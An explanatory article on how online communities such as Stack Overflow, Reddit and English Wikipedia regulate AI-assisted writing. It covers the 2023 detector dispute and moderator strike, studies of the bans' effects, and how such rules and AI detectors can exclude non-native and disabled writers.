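# Online community rules on AI-assisted writing and whom they exclude

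## AI-assisted writing, community rules and how they are enforced

A large language model (LLM) is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes text in response to instructions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used LLMs to write forum posts, answers to technical questions, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, and the communities that receive this writing have made rules about it. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, searched the rules of communities on the discussion site Reddit in the summer of 2023 and found that 4% of them mentioned AI, compared with 20% among the largest 1% of communities. Open-source software projects, which let outsiders propose changes to their code, have newer rules that are still changing. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, traced 92 stand-alone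 AI policies in these projects. Of these, 84 date from 2026, and the projects had already revised half of the 92.

Much of the disagreement concerns writing that falls between AI-assisted and AI-generated. In AI-assisted writing, a person supplies the ideas and first wording, then uses an LLM to correct, translate or revise the text. In AI-generated writing, the wording comes mainly from an LLM, even if a person supplied the idea or edited the result.

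### The range of uses

Writers used software for some of these tasks long before LLMs existed. The table runs roughly from the least machine involvement to the most.

| Use | What the writer supplies | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Spell-checking | A finished text | Corrects misspelt words and simple slips |
| Dictation clean-up | Speech, as a raw transcript | Adds punctuation, removes false starts, fixes misheard words |
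| Machine translation | A finished text in another language | Replaces every word and keeps the content |
| Light editing | A finished draft | Corrects grammar and single sentences, leaving most of the wording in place |
| Rewriting | A complete draft | Replaces much of the wording and may reorder the argument |
| Drafting from notes | Points, facts or an outline | Writes all the sentences |
| Full generation | A question or a short instruction | Supplies both content and wording |

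Translation fits this order badly because the software chooses every word but the ideas are still the writer's, so academic publishers treat it separately. The STM Association, a trade body for scholarly publishers, has separate categories for improving a text's language, translating it and drafting it in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). Heavy rewriting counts as drafting, as does text that an LLM produced from a prompt. Teachers might count heavier editing as help. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) tested seven instructions that a student could give an LLM, ranging from correcting only spelling and grammar to writing an essay from scratch. It treats all but the last as help that a class could plausibly allow, including revising the logic of an argument.

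Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measure the amount of editing with an edit ratio, which is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. If an LLM replaces 12 words of a 100-word post, the ratio is 0.12. Untouched human text scores 0, and Shan and colleagues assign fully generated text a score of 1. The ratio measures only changes in wording, so a faithful translation would score close to 1, and inserting a single "not" would score close to 0 even though it would reverse the writer's claim.

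When a writer uses the LLM also matters. Oxide, a computer company that publishes its staff guidance on LLMs, recommends using them to edit drafts that are already polished. Oxide believes that the rougher the draft, the more likely the LLM is to steer it towards something the writer never meant.

Sites do not agree on which of these uses produce "AI-generated" work. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, read the published policies of 40 popular social media sites in spring 2025 and found that only nine sites defined the term. TikTok counts any image, video or audio that AI has generated or modified. Pixiv, a site for artists, counts only work made entirely or mostly by AI.

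### Why communities object

One objection to AI-assisted writing, raised in Oxide's guidance, is that it undermines a social contract between writer and reader. Writing a paragraph normally takes more work than reading it, so a reader who struggles with a hard passage can assume that the author understood it. The reader can't assume this if an LLM wrote the passage, because the person who posted it may not even have read it.

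AI-generated posts create a staffing problem on sites where volunteers check what others post. In December 2022 the moderators of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reported that users were posting thousands of ChatGPT answers. The answers looked right, and establishing that they were wrong often took a close reading by someone who knew the subject. The moderators said in a statement, quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, that the volume had "effectively swamped" the volunteers.

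Software projects offer better measurements because every submission leaves a record. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) used data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast how many code changes would be proposed to 294 widely used projects in 2025. The actual number was 6.8% above the forecast, and the share accepted was about 1% below its forecast. For people who contributed only once, the accepted share was 18% below. The study had no comparison group and did not sort submissions by whether an LLM had written them, so it cannot show that LLMs caused the change. Some of the drop for one-time contributors could come from reviewers becoming warier of strangers. The data-transfer program cURL, whose developers used to pay for reports of security flaws, is a case closer to ordinary writing. Afroz and colleagues report that the share of valid reports fell from about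 one in six to one in twenty or thirty as AI-generated ones arrived, and the project ended the payments in January 2026.

Other objections would remain even if checking took no effort. Lloyd and colleagues interviewed fifteen moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI text. The moderators complained of posts that were inaccurate, badly written or off-topic. They also said that such posts left fewer chances for human connection, strained relationships and went against what their communities valued. The interviews took place within a year of ChatGPT's launch. The complaint about bad writing has weakened as models have improved, but the complaint about human connection still applies, because a better model doesn't help a support group member who wants to hear from someone with the same illness.

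The labour objection applies to some uses of AI much more than others. Someone who spends an hour on a post and then has an LLM correct the grammar has done more work than any reader will, and the correction probably makes the post quicker to read. But a moderator sees only the finished text, not the hour of work, so a community that wants to stop carelessly generated posts has to decide what to do about careful writers whose posts look similar.

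### Four kinds of rule

Some bans on LLM-written text also cover text that an LLM only revised. Gao and colleagues found site-wide bans at two of the 40 sites they studied, Stack Overflow and the review site Yelp.

A ban with exceptions forbids generated text but permits specific uses, such as spell-checking, copyediting or translation. Whoever drafts the exceptions has to decide where light editing ends and rewriting begins.

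Label and disclosure rules allow AI-assisted text if readers or editors learn how the author produced it. A label is a visible mark on the text, which either the author or the site can apply. Disclosure is the author's statement of how they used an LLM, and it may go only to an editor. These rules also need a threshold for when they apply. The publishing site Medium exempts grammar checkers from its disclosure rule, and the rule for the programming language Julia, quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), covers only "substantial contributions" from an AI tool. OpenInfra, a foundation for open-source infrastructure software, made the existing "Generated-By" label compulsory and added "Assisted-By" for lighter help, according to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026).

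An author-responsibility rule lets writers choose their tools and holds whoever posts the text responsible for its errors. Oxide takes this position on technical documentation, where readers care about correctness and hardly at all about who wrote the text, but it tells its staff never to let an LLM write their e-mails or chat messages.

Communities often combine these rules. Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies from popular or well-known open-source projects and organisations. Only 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions, while 83.3% permit or encourage it. Disclosure is compulsory in 48.8%, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable. These figures describe code. Only 42.3% of the policies cover communication, such as the comments contributors write to one another, and those that do tend to be restrictive, so a project can accept AI-written code but refuse an AI-written explanation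 of it.

### Three means of enforcement

Moderators need to know whether a post is wrong to enforce an author-responsibility rule, but to enforce a ban or a disclosure rule they need to know how the post was written, which the text alone may not show. Communities rely on user flags, moderators' judgement and detectors, often in combination.

A flag is a user's report that a post breaks the rules. Depending on the site, it can hide the post or send it to a moderator. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, call the users who flag "a volunteer corps of regulators" and stress that a flag registers an objection with almost no room to express its strength or the reasons for it. Even a menu of reasons may lack the right one. Gao and colleagues note, for example, that Stack Overflow directs users to report suspected AI text as plagiarism. A moderator who receives such a flag may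 not be able to tell whether the reader had evidence of LLM use or merely disliked the post.

Moderators look for "tells", as Lloyd and colleagues' interviewees called them, in the text and in the account's behaviour. The interviewees thought they could recognise AI text, but the work was slow and the signs were unreliable. They knew how users would take an accusation, so they were careful about making one. Moderators' confidence has not obviously grown since. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Reddit moderator admits that he and his fellow moderators cannot say for certain whether the content they handle comes from people or from AI.

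A detector is software that estimates whether, or how much of, a text came from an LLM. The two main kinds are statistical detectors and trained classifiers. Statistical detectors use an existing language model to measure how predictable a text's words are, on the premise that LLMs tend to choose likelier words than people do. Trained classifiers learn the difference from large collections of human and machine text. Because both kinds produce only an estimate, someone has to choose the score at which a post counts as AI-generated. Medium has human reviewers look at any text its detection tools flag.

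Detecting AI editing is a different task from detecting AI generation. Shan and colleagues used 14 measures of style to compare about 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts with 273,420 human texts that LLMs had edited. The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones and spread their words more evenly. Editing raised variety only slightly and made the spread less even, so it does not simply shift a text toward the generated style. Classifiers built on these measures could tell edited from generated text but were much weaker at telling edited from untouched human text. Neural detectors, which learn their own features, did better at that. Some newer tools estimate the degree of editing, and the score from *MixDetect* (2026) rose in 99.5% of cases after an AI edit. However, this increase is of limited use to moderators, who normally don't have the original text to compare.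 A ban that covers light editing is therefore likely to be harder to enforce than a ban on generation.

All three means produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a human-written text that a reader or detector wrongly takes for AI-generated. A false negative is an AI-generated text that passes as human. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gives a clear example of a false positive from 2024, when a reviewer complained that most of a book was AI-generated, although it had come out in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts misjudged as AI-generated. At a rate of 1%, a site whose members write 10,000 posts a week by hand would wrongly suspect 100 of them, however few AI posts it received. A stricter threshold for judging a text AI-generated would reduce false positives but let more AI-generated text through.

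### Three routes to exclusion

A rule can exclude people by forbidding a tool they rely on. Yelp's policy, for example, covers chatbots that "draft or revise" a review. Someone who thinks clearly in Portuguese but needs an LLM to write readable English can comply with such a rule only by posting worse English or not posting. A disabled writer who dictates and has an LLM tidy the transcript faces the same choice. In these cases the rule is working as written, so the community can change the outcome by changing the wording.

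People who have never used an LLM can still be accused of using one. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for school assignments. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this. The figures are self-reported and concern schoolwork, where the teacher knows the pupil, whereas a forum moderator usually knows much less about a new member. Mistakes may also be hard to correct. Gao and colleagues found 13 sites that applied AI labels automatically, and only two of them described an appeal for people whose own work had been labelled by mistake.

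The third route is deterrence, where the person never posts, so there is nothing to remove. Fear of an accusation, a rule too vague to follow or a label that carries a stigma can each deter people. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants trusted Airbnb hosts less when a label said that the host had used an AI writing assistant. The profiles were real and all written by people, so the label alone lowered trust. How far this effect extends to other settings is unresolved.

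There is little evidence on how many people stay away, and people who decide against posting leave no record for researchers to count. One of the eleven users Pang and colleagues interviewed leaves a discussion when "fights break out over who used AI", and another worries that Reddit moderators will delete her post on suspicion of AI use. In their survey of 217 people, respondents reported commenting much less than before generative AI, but many could now get a quick answer from a chatbot, which is reason enough to do so.

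A rule change that removes one cause of exclusion can leave another in place. An exception for translation lets non-native writers use AI to translate their posts, but readers may still flag those posts for sounding like ChatGPT. Replacing a ban with a compulsory label also lets these writers post, but the label may make readers distrust them. Holding people responsible for whatever they post avoids both problems, but they may be unable to check the English they are responsible for.

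## Stack Overflow: a ban that covers rewording

Stack Overflow is the largest of nearly 180 question-and-answer sites that one company runs as the Stack Exchange network. Members vote on each other's answers, and volunteer moderators can delete posts and suspend accounts. The site's rule on LLMs is one of the oldest and strictest anywhere. Members may not post an answer that an LLM wrote, or one that they wrote themselves and had an LLM reword.

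### The ban and its reasons

The rule came from the moderators who happened to be online the weekend after ChatGPT's release. They posted it on Monday, 5 December 2022, after consulting the company, and called it temporary. They did not think a few volunteers had the right to impose a permanent rule, they recount in Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the page that carries the rule. Members voted heavily in favour. The company then let each site in its network decide for itself, and Stack Overflow kept its ban.

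The moderators banned ChatGPT's answers because they were plausible but too often wrong, and because people who could not or would not check them were posting them by the thousand. To cope, the moderators decided to act against users instead of judging posts one at a time. They therefore impose sanctions "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable", so a correct AI-generated answer can get its poster suspended.

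As of 29 July 2026, Stack Overflow bans "all use" of generative AI in posting content, and it gives using an AI generator to "reword" one's answers as an example. The ban covers everything on the site except what members write about themselves on their profiles. The help page *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* extends it to content crafted "in part or in whole" with a tool that writes a response to a prompt.

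Neither page mentions translation or grammar correction. A member who puts a Portuguese draft through a conventional translation program could argue that the definition doesn't cover it, because the program takes a text rather than a prompt. If the same member asks ChatGPT to translate the draft, the request is a prompt and the ban applies, even though the two English versions may be almost identical.

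The moderators' reasons do not apply well to rewording, because a member who uses an LLM to improve the English of an answer has already supplied the expertise and effort that the moderators found missing. The LLM might still change a technical claim without a writer with weak English noticing. A better argument for the wide ban may be that a narrower one would be hard to enforce, although the moderators do not make this argument on the policy page. If rewording were allowed, anyone caught posting a generated answer could claim that the LLM had only reworded their own draft, and a moderator who had not seen the draft could not disprove it.

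Other sites in the network have different rules. MathOverflow, where research mathematicians ask each other questions, treats AI editing and translation as more acceptable than generation, provided the writer documents the use. It also warns that posting such text frequently can be disruptive. A mathematician can therefore use an LLM to correct the English of a MathOverflow question, with a note saying so, but doing the same on Stack Overflow would break the rules.

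### The ban beside the company's own AI

Stack Overflow members asked 1,304 questions in July 2026, about 42 a day, down from 207,000 in March 2014, according to the Chinese business news site Huxiu (*Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退*, 2026). The argument from volume is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, but it may still hold to some extent because Huxiu also reports that experienced contributors are leaving faster. The strength of the argument from correctness depends on how good the models have become.

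Meanwhile, the company has added AI to its own services. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes an experimental assistant that helps members frame their questions, and a trial of AI-written answers that stay hidden until community members verify them. In an October 2026 post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company described a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate service where AI agents share knowledge and verify solutions.

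These features don't strictly contradict the ban. When the company supplies an AI answer, readers can know where it came from, whereas a member who pastes one in presents it as their own. But a trial of AI-written answers is hard to reconcile with one of the help page's reasons for the ban, which is that there is no sense in providing AI answers on the site when people can get them elsewhere. The arrangement is also awkward for people who struggle with English, because they can use the company's AI to help frame a question but aren't allowed to have an LLM of their own choosing reword it.

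### The order to stop using detectors

At first the company helped moderators enforce the ban by letting them suspend Stack Overflow users for 30 days for using ChatGPT, without shorter suspensions first. It withdrew that permission on 29 May 2023, in an order it posted on a private forum for moderators. In that order, which Stack Exchange (2023) published in full two months later, the company told moderators to stop treating detector results as evidence and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general.

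The company had tested detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release. The detectors classed 32% of these posts as AI-generated, give or take 6 percentage points. If moderators acted whenever either of two detectors flagged a post, the error rate rose to around 50%. If they acted only when several detectors flagged it, the rate fell to 12%, give or take 7 points, which the company still considered too high.

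These percentages are false positive rates, not the share of accusations that are wrong. That share also depends on which posts moderators check. The order confused the two when it warned that half of the posts flagged by either detector could be human-written.

If a moderator checks 1,000 posts and an LLM wrote 50 of them, detectors with the 12% rate will wrongly flag about 114 of the 950 human-written posts. They will correctly flag at most 50, so most accusations will be false, and using the detectors this way is indefensible. If the moderator instead checks only 100 posts that already look suspicious for other reasons, and an LLM wrote 80 of them, the detectors will wrongly flag two or three of the 20 human-written posts, which is perhaps tolerable.

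Moderators replied that they worked much more like the second case. Many flags, they said, came from members who had used a detector to confirm a hunch, but moderators decided on other grounds, such as how fast someone was posting and whether the writing style fitted. They also complained that the company had never asked how they used detectors. It seemed to have assumed they treated any score above 50% as strong evidence, when such a score can mean the detector is unsure.

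Under the order, the only evidence moderators could use was an admission by the author, "freely given", and they were not to ask for one. The company counted obvious leftover text from ChatGPT as an admission, such as a sentence about the date when its knowledge ends. Rapid posting could prompt a moderator to review the quality of someone's answers but could not justify a suspension for AI use. Moderators also had to reject flags based on intuition, because the company believed that members had learned what ChatGPT "sounds like" from faulty detectors.

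Moderators could still suspend someone for repeatedly posting poor answers, as long as they gave quality as the reason. This meant assessing the answers, the work that had overwhelmed them in December. *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a notice to members of the sister site Server Fault, concluded that AI-generated posts were now allowed if they met the other guidelines.

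### Countries as a stand-in for language

The company also claimed that enforcement was biased against people whose first language was not English. It cited outside research in which detectors misjudged non-native writers far more often than others, and it looked for the same pattern in its own suspensions. It had no data on members' first languages, so it used their countries instead, assuming that a bias against non-native writers would appear as a bias against particular countries.

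For each country, the company compared the number of suspensions for ChatGPT use with the number expected from that country's share of participation. A ratio of 1 means a country's members were suspended in proportion to their activity.

| Country | Suspensions relative to participation |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | 3.6 |
| Bangladesh | 2.7 |
| India | 1.75 |
| United States | 0.6 |

On these figures, a given amount of activity from Pakistan led to six times as many suspensions as the same amount from the United States. Sweden, Great Britain and Australia were at about the American level. The company said the detectors appeared to work unfairly against people in southeast Asia, the Middle East and most of Africa, and in favour of people in North America, Europe and Oceania. It blamed the tools and said it did not believe moderators were consciously biased. It did not share the raw data, so nobody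 outside the company could tell how many suspensions each ratio was based on.

The ratios show a large difference between countries but not its cause. Suppose that a share *u* of a country's members use an LLM in their posts, that moderators catch each of them with probability *d*, and that they wrongly suspend each of the others with probability *f*. The country's suspension rate is then

*ud* + (1 − *u*)*f*.

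The company could observe only the total suspension rate, and it attributed the differences between countries mainly to *f*. A hypothetical example shows how much this assumes. If 2% of members in one country use an LLM, and moderators catch half of them and wrongly suspend 0.1% of everyone else, the suspension rate is about 1.1%. A second country could have six times that rate because moderators there wrongly suspend 5.7% of people who never used an LLM, or because 13% of its members use one, with wrongful suspensions no more common than in the first country.

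Country is also a poor proxy for language, since many members in the United States learned English as a second language. Most Swedes do not have English as their first language, yet Sweden's ratio was about the same as that of the United States, which suggests that being a non-native writer is not enough to attract suspensions. Fluency may matter more than first language, since many Swedes write English very well, but the company measured neither.

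### How moderators replied

Several replies to the published order argued that AI use could differ between countries. One commenter suggested that a country with twice the expected suspensions might simply have more ChatGPT enthusiasts. The company's 2023 survey of developers gives this some support, since 83.6% of respondents from India used AI tools or planned to, the highest share of any country. However, the survey asked about developers' work in general, not their posts on Stack Overflow.

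A moderator of nearly ten years compared the figures with spam, much of which came from two or three cities in India and Pakistan. He asked whether this meant that those cities were unjustly targeted or that they sent more spam. He added that readers could take the company's analysis as an accusation of racism. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary members who flag posts can't see where the writer lives unless the writer's profile shows it. This answers a charge of deliberate discrimination, but not the company's actual argument that detectors and readers react to features of the English itself.

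Others took the possibility of bias more seriously. One wrote that such bias, if real, was something to "work hard to stamp out", and asked for more investigation. Only the company could do this, because only it could match large numbers of users to locations.

One member who had flagged many posts said that their grammar was "absolutely perfect" and that he suspected ChatGPT before he looked at the poster's name. He meant this as evidence that he had not singled out foreigners. But a writer with weak English can also get perfect grammar by asking an LLM to reword an answer. Stack Overflow's ban covers rewording, so suspending that writer is not a false positive, and better detection would make suspension more likely.

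The company and the moderators could therefore both have been right. Members in Pakistan may have used LLMs more often, as the moderators suggested, perhaps partly because they found it harder to write in English. The company proposed to protect these writers by demanding better evidence, which would help those who had not used an LLM. But it did not propose to allow rewording, so members who used an LLM for that would still have broken the rules.

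### The strike and the settlement

The day after the private order, the company published a shorter version for all members. The company said there that it had asked moderators to apply "a very strict standard of evidence", but did not say that this meant an unprompted confession. Moderators immediately said that the public version did not match their instructions. To members who could see only the public version, the moderators seemed to be objecting to a reasonable request.

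Many moderators then went on strike, from June to August 2023 according to Liu (2026), *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*. In an open letter reported by The Decoder, the strikers objected that they could no longer remove content simply because it was AI-generated, and warned of a flood of misinformation and plagiarism. Many of the later comments were complaints that the company had not consulted the moderators and had ignored their corrections afterwards.

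On 26 July the company released the full order and announced that it no longer applied. Moderators and other experienced members were helping to write an interim policy to replace it, and the two sides were moving towards agreement on signs by which a person could identify AI-generated text without a confession. The strike ended in August with moderators able to enforce the ban again. The 2026 wording provides for sanctions against anyone "believed to have used" an LLM and does not require an admission.

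The settlement restored moderators' discretion and, with it, some of the risk to non-native writers. In its May order, the company had refused to accept structural similarities between someone's answers as evidence, because detectors seemed to pick up patterns that non-native writers rely on. Moderators may pick up the same patterns, but unlike detectors, they can weigh them against other signs, such as invented facts or a sudden change in writing style.

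### Effects on questions and answers

*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 Stack Exchange communities that announced a ban on AI-generated content between ChatGPT's release and April 2023 with communities that had no ban. Its difference-in-differences design takes the change in an outcome in the communities with a ban and subtracts the change over the same period in those without one. This removes trends that affected the whole network, provided that the two groups would have developed in the same way without the bans.

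To make that assumption more plausible, Ma and colleagues matched communities on features such as age, subject, number of questions and share of questions answered. This left 15 communities with bans and 85 without. None of them received more than about 525 questions in a week. Stack Overflow received far more at the time, so it appears not to be in the sample.

After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% on average, while the number of answers per question did not change. Ma and colleagues also measured the share of questions that got a timely, satisfactory answer, meaning one the asker accepted within eight hours. That share fell by 3.3 percentage points. Its average was only about 16%, so this was a relative drop of roughly a fifth.

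Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology, such as those on the arts, culture and everyday life. The number of questions there rose by more than 20%, and the share resolved quickly fell by 6.7 percentage points. Ma and colleagues suggest that people asked more because they valued answers from other people, and that answers came more slowly because contributors could no longer use an LLM to write them. Questions also became longer and more subjective after a ban, which would itself make them slower to answer.

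The effect across all communities was no longer significant when Ma and colleagues used a different estimator, designed for policies that begin at different times. The effects outside science and technology remained, but they are based on fewer than 15 bans. The study also compares bans with a weaker rule rather than with no rule, because even on sites that permit AI-generated text, the company treats it as "not your own work" and requires members to credit the source.

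Wang and Zheng (2024) studied the same network in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* and reached a different result. They compared each site that had a ban with a weighted mix of sites that didn't, and found declines in both the number and the quality of questions and answers. Ma and colleagues note that Stack Overflow dominated Wang and Zheng's sample, which might explain part of the disagreement, but their own estimate for science and technology communities was no change. The effect of a ban on participation is still uncertain.

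It is also unclear how far members obeyed the bans. Ma and colleagues ran a detector on about 230,000 answers and classed 3.6% as AI-generated. After the bans, the rate fell sharply in the communities that had adopted them and rose slightly in the others. The simplest explanation is that people stopped posting generated answers or moderators removed them. A detector that tends to mistake non-native English for AI text, as the company feared of the ones it tested, would also show a fall if non-native writers stopped posting.

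Liu counted answers containing any of 56 words that LLMs overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", instead of using detectors. The study covered 3.8 million answers on 170 of the network's sites, excluding Stack Overflow. From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. The rise was concentrated on sites where members seldom revised their answers soon after posting. An LLM may add such words whether it writes an answer or rewords a person's, so the count can't distinguish the two uses. Liu also had no record of which sites had bans, so the study does not show whether bans reduced LLM use.

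### Stack Overflow compared with a subreddit

Stack Overflow's own ban is harder to study because there is no identical site without a ban to compare it with. *Unraveling the Impact*, by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan, uses AskProgramming, a Reddit community for programming questions, as the comparison. It is also a difference-in-differences study, but it compares two sites instead of a hundred. The paper first circulated in 2023 and later appeared in the journal *Information Systems Research*.

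After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than those on AskProgramming. They also received more upvotes, about 0.4 and 0.8 more per answer in two of the regressions in the online appendix to *Unraveling the Impact*. But members posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis suggested that fewer people contributed for the first time. Members with more reputation, the points they earn from other people's votes, reduced their answering more than those with less.

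These results are difficult to interpret because Stack Overflow introduced its ban only five days after ChatGPT's release. A programmer who stopped asking questions there in January 2023 may have been put off by the ban, or may have been getting answers from ChatGPT. Comparing Stack Overflow with AskProgramming corrects for this only if ChatGPT drew people away from both sites equally. Stack Overflow may have lost more users to ChatGPT because it is full of short factual questions about code, while AskProgramming is a discussion forum.

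Borwankar and colleagues tried to address the problem with two more tests. One used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which took the tool away after people had begun to use it. In the other, 440 people imagined answering a question on a forum that had just banned generative AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, they said on average that they would put in more effort (0.62), be friendlier (0.38) and show slightly deeper knowledge (0.11). These tests support the finding about better answers but not the one about newcomers, because participants in the experiment were asked to imagine writing an answer and could not choose to stay away.

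### Why neither study measures non-native writers

Neither study has data on anyone's first language. Ma and colleagues count each community's weekly posts, and that total can rise while a particular group leaves. Suppose a community received 100 questions a week before a ban. If 20 non-native writers then stopped asking their weekly questions and other members asked 33 more, the data would show only the 13% increase. Ma and colleagues did find that experienced members accounted for more of the questions and answers after a ban, but that would happen if newcomers left or if experienced members became more active.

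*Unraveling the Impact* comes closer because Borwankar and colleagues follow individual accounts. But the drop they report in first-time contributors covers newcomers of every language, and newcomers have no earlier posts that researchers could use to guess how well they write English.

Researchers could learn more about established members, because nearly everything those members posted before December 2022 is their own English. Researchers could use features of that writing to identify the less fluent writers and check whether they posted less after the ban. The company could add members' countries, though that data would have the same weaknesses as in 2023. Neither method would count people who read that they could not have an LLM reword their answers and never opened an account.

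## Wikipedia and technical forums: exceptions for copyediting and translation

English Wikipedia and Stack Overflow both forbid using an LLM to generate or rewrite text. But Wikipedia makes exceptions for basic copyediting and translation, and several technical forums make similar ones. These exceptions let non-native writers take part without breaking the rules, if they can meet the conditions and readers accept the result.

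### English Wikipedia's guideline of March 2026

The volunteer editors who write English Wikipedia also make its rules. Their November 2025 guideline was only against generating new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), so it did not cover LLM text added to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a ban on using LLMs to "generate or rewrite" article content (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The vote was 40 to 2 (Information Age, *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*).

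Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the new guideline, was worried about the volume of AI-generated content. A suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles earlier that month. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes Lebleu's warning that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

The guideline's stated reason is that LLM text often violates Wikipedia's content policies. Articles may contain only what published sources support, and LLMs tend to add unsupported claims. Using an LLM to edit existing text carries a similar risk. If a source reports that a drug may reduce pain, and an LLM rewrites the sentence as "the drug reduces pain", the English is better but the citation no longer supports the claim.

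The first exception lets editors ask an LLM for changes to their own writing, as long as they review each change and the LLM adds no content. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models originally called these changes "refinements". Editors had narrowed the term to "basic copyedits" by 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the text.

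Wikipedia's information page on large language models explains the rules but is not itself a rule. It defines basic copyediting narrowly as fixing spelling, punctuation, capitalization and simple formatting, and occasionally cutting a redundant phrase or splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that needs "fundamental rephrasing" counts as rewriting, which remains forbidden.

The copyediting exception is narrower than light editing because grammar is not on its list of permitted changes. Suppose a Portuguese speaker writes, "The bridge suffered three times reconstruction." An LLM is allowed to correct any misspelling in that sentence. Changing it to "The bridge was rebuilt three times" keeps the meaning but replaces much of the wording, and editors could reasonably disagree about whether that is a copyedit. The weaker a writer's English, the more of their sentences will need changes like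 this.

The ban doesn't cover asking an LLM for advice, so the writer could instead ask what is wrong with the sentence and then write a new one, possibly choosing the same six words.

The rules are looser on talk pages, where editors discuss articles. A non-native speaker may use an LLM there to check grammar or translate unfamiliar words. The information page recommends translating whole comments with a program such as DeepL or Google Translate instead of a chatbot. Editors may hide comments that are obviously LLM-generated, and someone who keeps posting them may be blocked.

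### Why style alone cannot justify a sanction

Under the March guideline, editors need more than "stylistic or linguistic signs" to justify sanctions, because some people simply write like LLMs. Editors should instead consider whether the text complies with the content policies and what else its author has done recently.

A second reason is that, under the exceptions, someone who has an LLM copyedit a paragraph, or who translates an article in the permitted way, may leave typical LLM phrasing in the text without breaking any rule. Even knowing for certain that someone had used an LLM on the text would not prove a violation.

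Wikipedia can ask for better evidence of LLM use because it has more evidence available than most forums. Its articles cite sources that other editors can look up, and the site keeps a public record of every edit. A reference to a book that doesn't exist is much stronger evidence of careless LLM use than frequent use of the word "crucial".

The 2025 speedy deletion rule relies on this stronger kind of evidence. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, but heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that administrators may skip it for articles that are obviously machine-generated and unchecked. One qualifying sign is text that the LLM addressed to its user. On the discussion site Lemmy, the user coyotino quotes an example from 404 Media's report: "Here is your Wikipedia article on…". The other sign is plainly wrong references, such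 as citations of nonexistent works.

Both signs suggest that nobody read the article properly before posting it. An article that a non-native writer produced with an LLM and checked carefully should therefore be safe from speedy deletion, though it may still break the March guideline. The signs are rare enough that the rule seldom applies, according to the information page. Most suspected articles go through the ordinary process.

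Editors have since added a broader procedure. By June 2026, Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allowed editors to revert a user's edits to existing articles without reviewing them if that user "has been determined to have a history of AI use". They could also propose deleting pages on which the user was the only significant contributor. Anyone who wants to restore the text must first check it, which can include confirming that the sources support it and rewriting it to correct the tone.

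This saves volunteers from examining hundreds of edits to find the bad ones. But it also makes misjudging a user more harmful, because the user could lose sound work that nobody has read. The rule against relying on style protects non-native writers only if editors also follow it when they decide who has a history of AI use.

### Translating Wikipedia articles

The second exception lets editors use an LLM to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, they must know both languages well enough to confirm the translation is accurate. They must also remove anything the LLM invented and check that the article's sources support the translated text.

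The translation exception does not cover unpublished drafts. A Portuguese speaker who writes a new article in Portuguese can't have an LLM translate it straight into English Wikipedia, but could publish it on Portuguese Wikipedia first and then translate it. They would still need good English, or help from someone who has it. Editors may keep a raw translation in a personal workspace or a draft area if they tag it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages.

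The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit organisation, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with LLMs. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, it relied mostly on cheap contractors in the Global South and advertised $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week. Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences added without explanation. One on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs based on unrelated material. Other editors complained that many translators had very poor English and either did not read their work through or could not see its problems.

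Lebleu's check was too small to give an error rate, and volunteers translating articles they care about may do better than contractors working through a list. But even a perfectly bilingual reader would miss some of these errors. One draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a book page that does not mention the family. The sentence could read well in both languages, so a reader would have to open the book to find the mistake.

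Editors chose to restrict the association's translators instead of banning them. A translator who receives four justified warnings within six months can be blocked for one more claim that the sources do not support. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, said translators would start using a second LLM to compare each draft with the original, in addition to checking it themselves.

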